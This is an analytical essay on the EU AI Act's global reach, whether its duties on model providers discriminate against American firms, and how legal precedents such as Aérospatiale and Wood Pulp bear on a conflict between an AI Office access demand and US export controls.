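*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* predicts that the Act will influence other countries' laws, but less than the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because governments now have more alternatives to copy. That seems likely. The US government has rejected the European approach for itself, so the Act can affect Americans mainly through companies' voluntary compliance.

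### Is a burden on American firms discrimination?

The duties depend on what a model can do and whether it is on the EU market, not on the developer's nationality, so the French company Mistral must follow the same rules as OpenAI. American companies bear more of the total cost of compliance mainly because they supply more of the leading models, and they also earn most of the revenue from those models.

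Neutral rules can still discriminate in practice. If the EU had set its systemic-risk threshold just above the size of Europe's largest model, American firms would have good reason to suspect protectionism. But Nagrath's own figures include a European developer above the threshold. The maximum fine is also at least €15 million however small the company, which is a heavier burden on small companies, including European ones.

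Her comparison with China is less convincing than it appears. She writes that Chinese developers face no comparable burden because they have few European customers: Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of Europe's chatbot market, and only 2% of German companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek. But testing and documenting a model costs roughly the same however many European users it has, so a Chinese developer that complied would pay more per customer.

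Enforcement could still be unequal. The Commission can put much more pressure on Microsoft than on a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and has no assets in Europe. The AI Office has not named all the companies that received its requests for information, so outsiders can't check whether it asks Mistral the same questions as OpenAI.

Trade law offers no clear answer. WTO rules generally forbid a country from treating foreign suppliers worse than similar domestic ones in the services it has agreed to open. They also restrict product standards that limit trade more than necessary. It is unclear whether a model that customers use over the internet is a product, a service or both.

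*EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) argues that the Act is difficult to judge under the existing WTO agreements, which do not suit the technology. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) identifies a possible conflict between WTO rules and the Act's bans on certain AI systems, such as those for social scoring. Those bans are separate from the duties of model providers. The United States could argue that the duties also restrict trade too much, but their higher cost for American firms would not by itself prove discrimination.

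### If the AI Office demands access and Washington forbids it

A developer could receive contradictory orders from the US and the EU. The closest real case came in June 2026, when the EU lost the prospect of using Mythos days after Anthropic offered it (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). But Anthropic's offer was voluntary, and the AI Office's powers had not yet taken effect.

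An unnamed EU official admitted that the EU could have trouble getting access to a model again, according to an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. Suppose an American developer sells a model in Europe with strong safeguards, and the AI Office uses Article 92 to demand a version without them so it can test how much the model could help hackers. The EU and US orders would conflict directly if the US Commerce Department allowed ordinary sales to continue but forbade the developer to give any foreigner the unprotected version.

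No court is known to have decided such a conflict over an AI model, so the analysis below applies existing law and older cases by analogy.

| What the developer could do | Consequence in the EU | Consequence in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | Possible fine and restrictions on the model | None |
| Give access without a licence | None for refusing access | Possible fines, and prison for people who deliberately break the rules |
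| Apply for a US licence | Possible fine if the Office's deadline passes first | None |
| Offer a more limited test | Depends on whether the Office accepts it | None if the order allows the test |
| Leave the EU market | Still liable for earlier infringements | None |

Refusing the AI Office would be the safest choice for the developer's staff. A deliberate violation of US export-control law can lead to up to 20 years in prison, whereas the AI Act's penalties for model providers are fines on the company. The developer's servers and most of its engineers would probably also be in the United States.

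The developer would need to apply for a licence immediately, tell the Office about the American order and ask for more time, which would help show that it was not using the order as an excuse. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so the developer could argue that it had no lawful way to comply. The Commission might answer that refusing was still intentional, but it would have trouble justifying the maximum fine.

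Moving the test to California would not solve the problem. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can be a "deemed export" even inside the United States. It is disputed whether this rule covers the use of a model, but the June directive treated such use as a deemed export.

The Office might appoint American citizens to do the testing. They could use the model without exporting it, then report to Brussels on how dangerous it was. The US government might still object to a report that included working attack code or enough detail to reproduce it.

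### Why earlier conflicts offer only partial answers

In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the American producers argued that when two states give a company contradictory orders, each must use its powers with moderation. The European Court of Justice did not decide whether international law contains such a rule, because US law allowed the producers to form an export cartel but did not require it. They could obey both governments by competing normally. In the AI example the developer could not obey both, so an EU court might have to decide whether the rule exists.

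The closest American case is *Aérospatiale*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1987. People suing two state-owned French aircraft companies in the United States wanted documents held in France. The companies argued that the plaintiffs should first request them through an international treaty on evidence, and cited a French law that restricted handing over documents for foreign lawsuits.

The Court ruled that the French law did not remove an American judge's power to order the companies to produce the documents. The companies had chosen to sell aircraft in the United States and had to accept the same legal burdens as their American competitors. The Commission could make nearly the same argument about an American developer that sells its model in Europe.

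But the justices did not allow judges to ignore the other country's interests. They listed five factors for a comity analysis, which could work as follows in a dispute over a model:

| Factor in *Aérospatiale* | Effect on the AI Office's demand |
|---|---|
| How important the information is | Stronger after a specific warning of danger |
| How specific the request is | Stronger for a defined hacking test than for "all internal access" |
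| Where the information came from | Weaker, because the developer built the model in the United States |
| Whether there is another way to get it | Weaker if US citizens or a limited test could supply the answer |
| Which country's important interests would suffer more | Uncertain, because both governments would cite public safety or national security |

The comparison is limited because *Aérospatiale* was a civil lawsuit, in which a judge could weigh both countries' interests. In the AI case, the Commission would make the demand itself, and an EU court would review it only if the developer challenged it. EU judges also do not have to follow the American decision. A US national security order would be a more serious obstacle than the French law, which the justices said American courts need not "adhere blindly" to.

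Four justices, dissenting in part, feared that judges would weigh the interests badly case by case and rely too readily on their own country's procedures. The Commission could face the same criticism, since it would be judging the importance of its own investigation.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over customers' data to US investigators with a valid legal order, even if the data is on a server abroad. The law does not help an EU regulator test a model, but it gives the Commission a useful argument that the US government itself sometimes cares more about whether a company controls the data than where the server is.

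The EU's *blocking statute* of 1996 forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, mainly against Cuba and Iran. It does not list US export controls on AI models. Even if the EU added them, the statute would cover a developer's Irish subsidiary but not its parent company in California, which controls the model. The subsidiary would then have to ignore an American order but would still be unable to supply what the Office wanted.

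In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such pressure matters, in a dispute over a German phone company's decision to end its contracts with an Iranian bank. The Court said that a judge applying the blocking statute must consider whether keeping the contracts would cause the company disproportionate economic losses. A developer could use similar reasoning to ask for a smaller fine under the AI Act.

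The EU and the United States could avoid the worst conflicts by consulting each other before either issues an order. In *Wood Pulp*, the Commission consulted the American authorities under an international recommendation on competition cases, and they raised no objection. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the two sides could agree on who may test a model and which results may leave the United States.

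Without an agreement, the Commission could bar a model from sale in the EU if it could not test it properly. It would need evidence that the restriction was necessary, and European customers would lose access to the model, but nobody in California would have to break American law to carry it out. The official quoted by AFP admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends so heavily on their technology.
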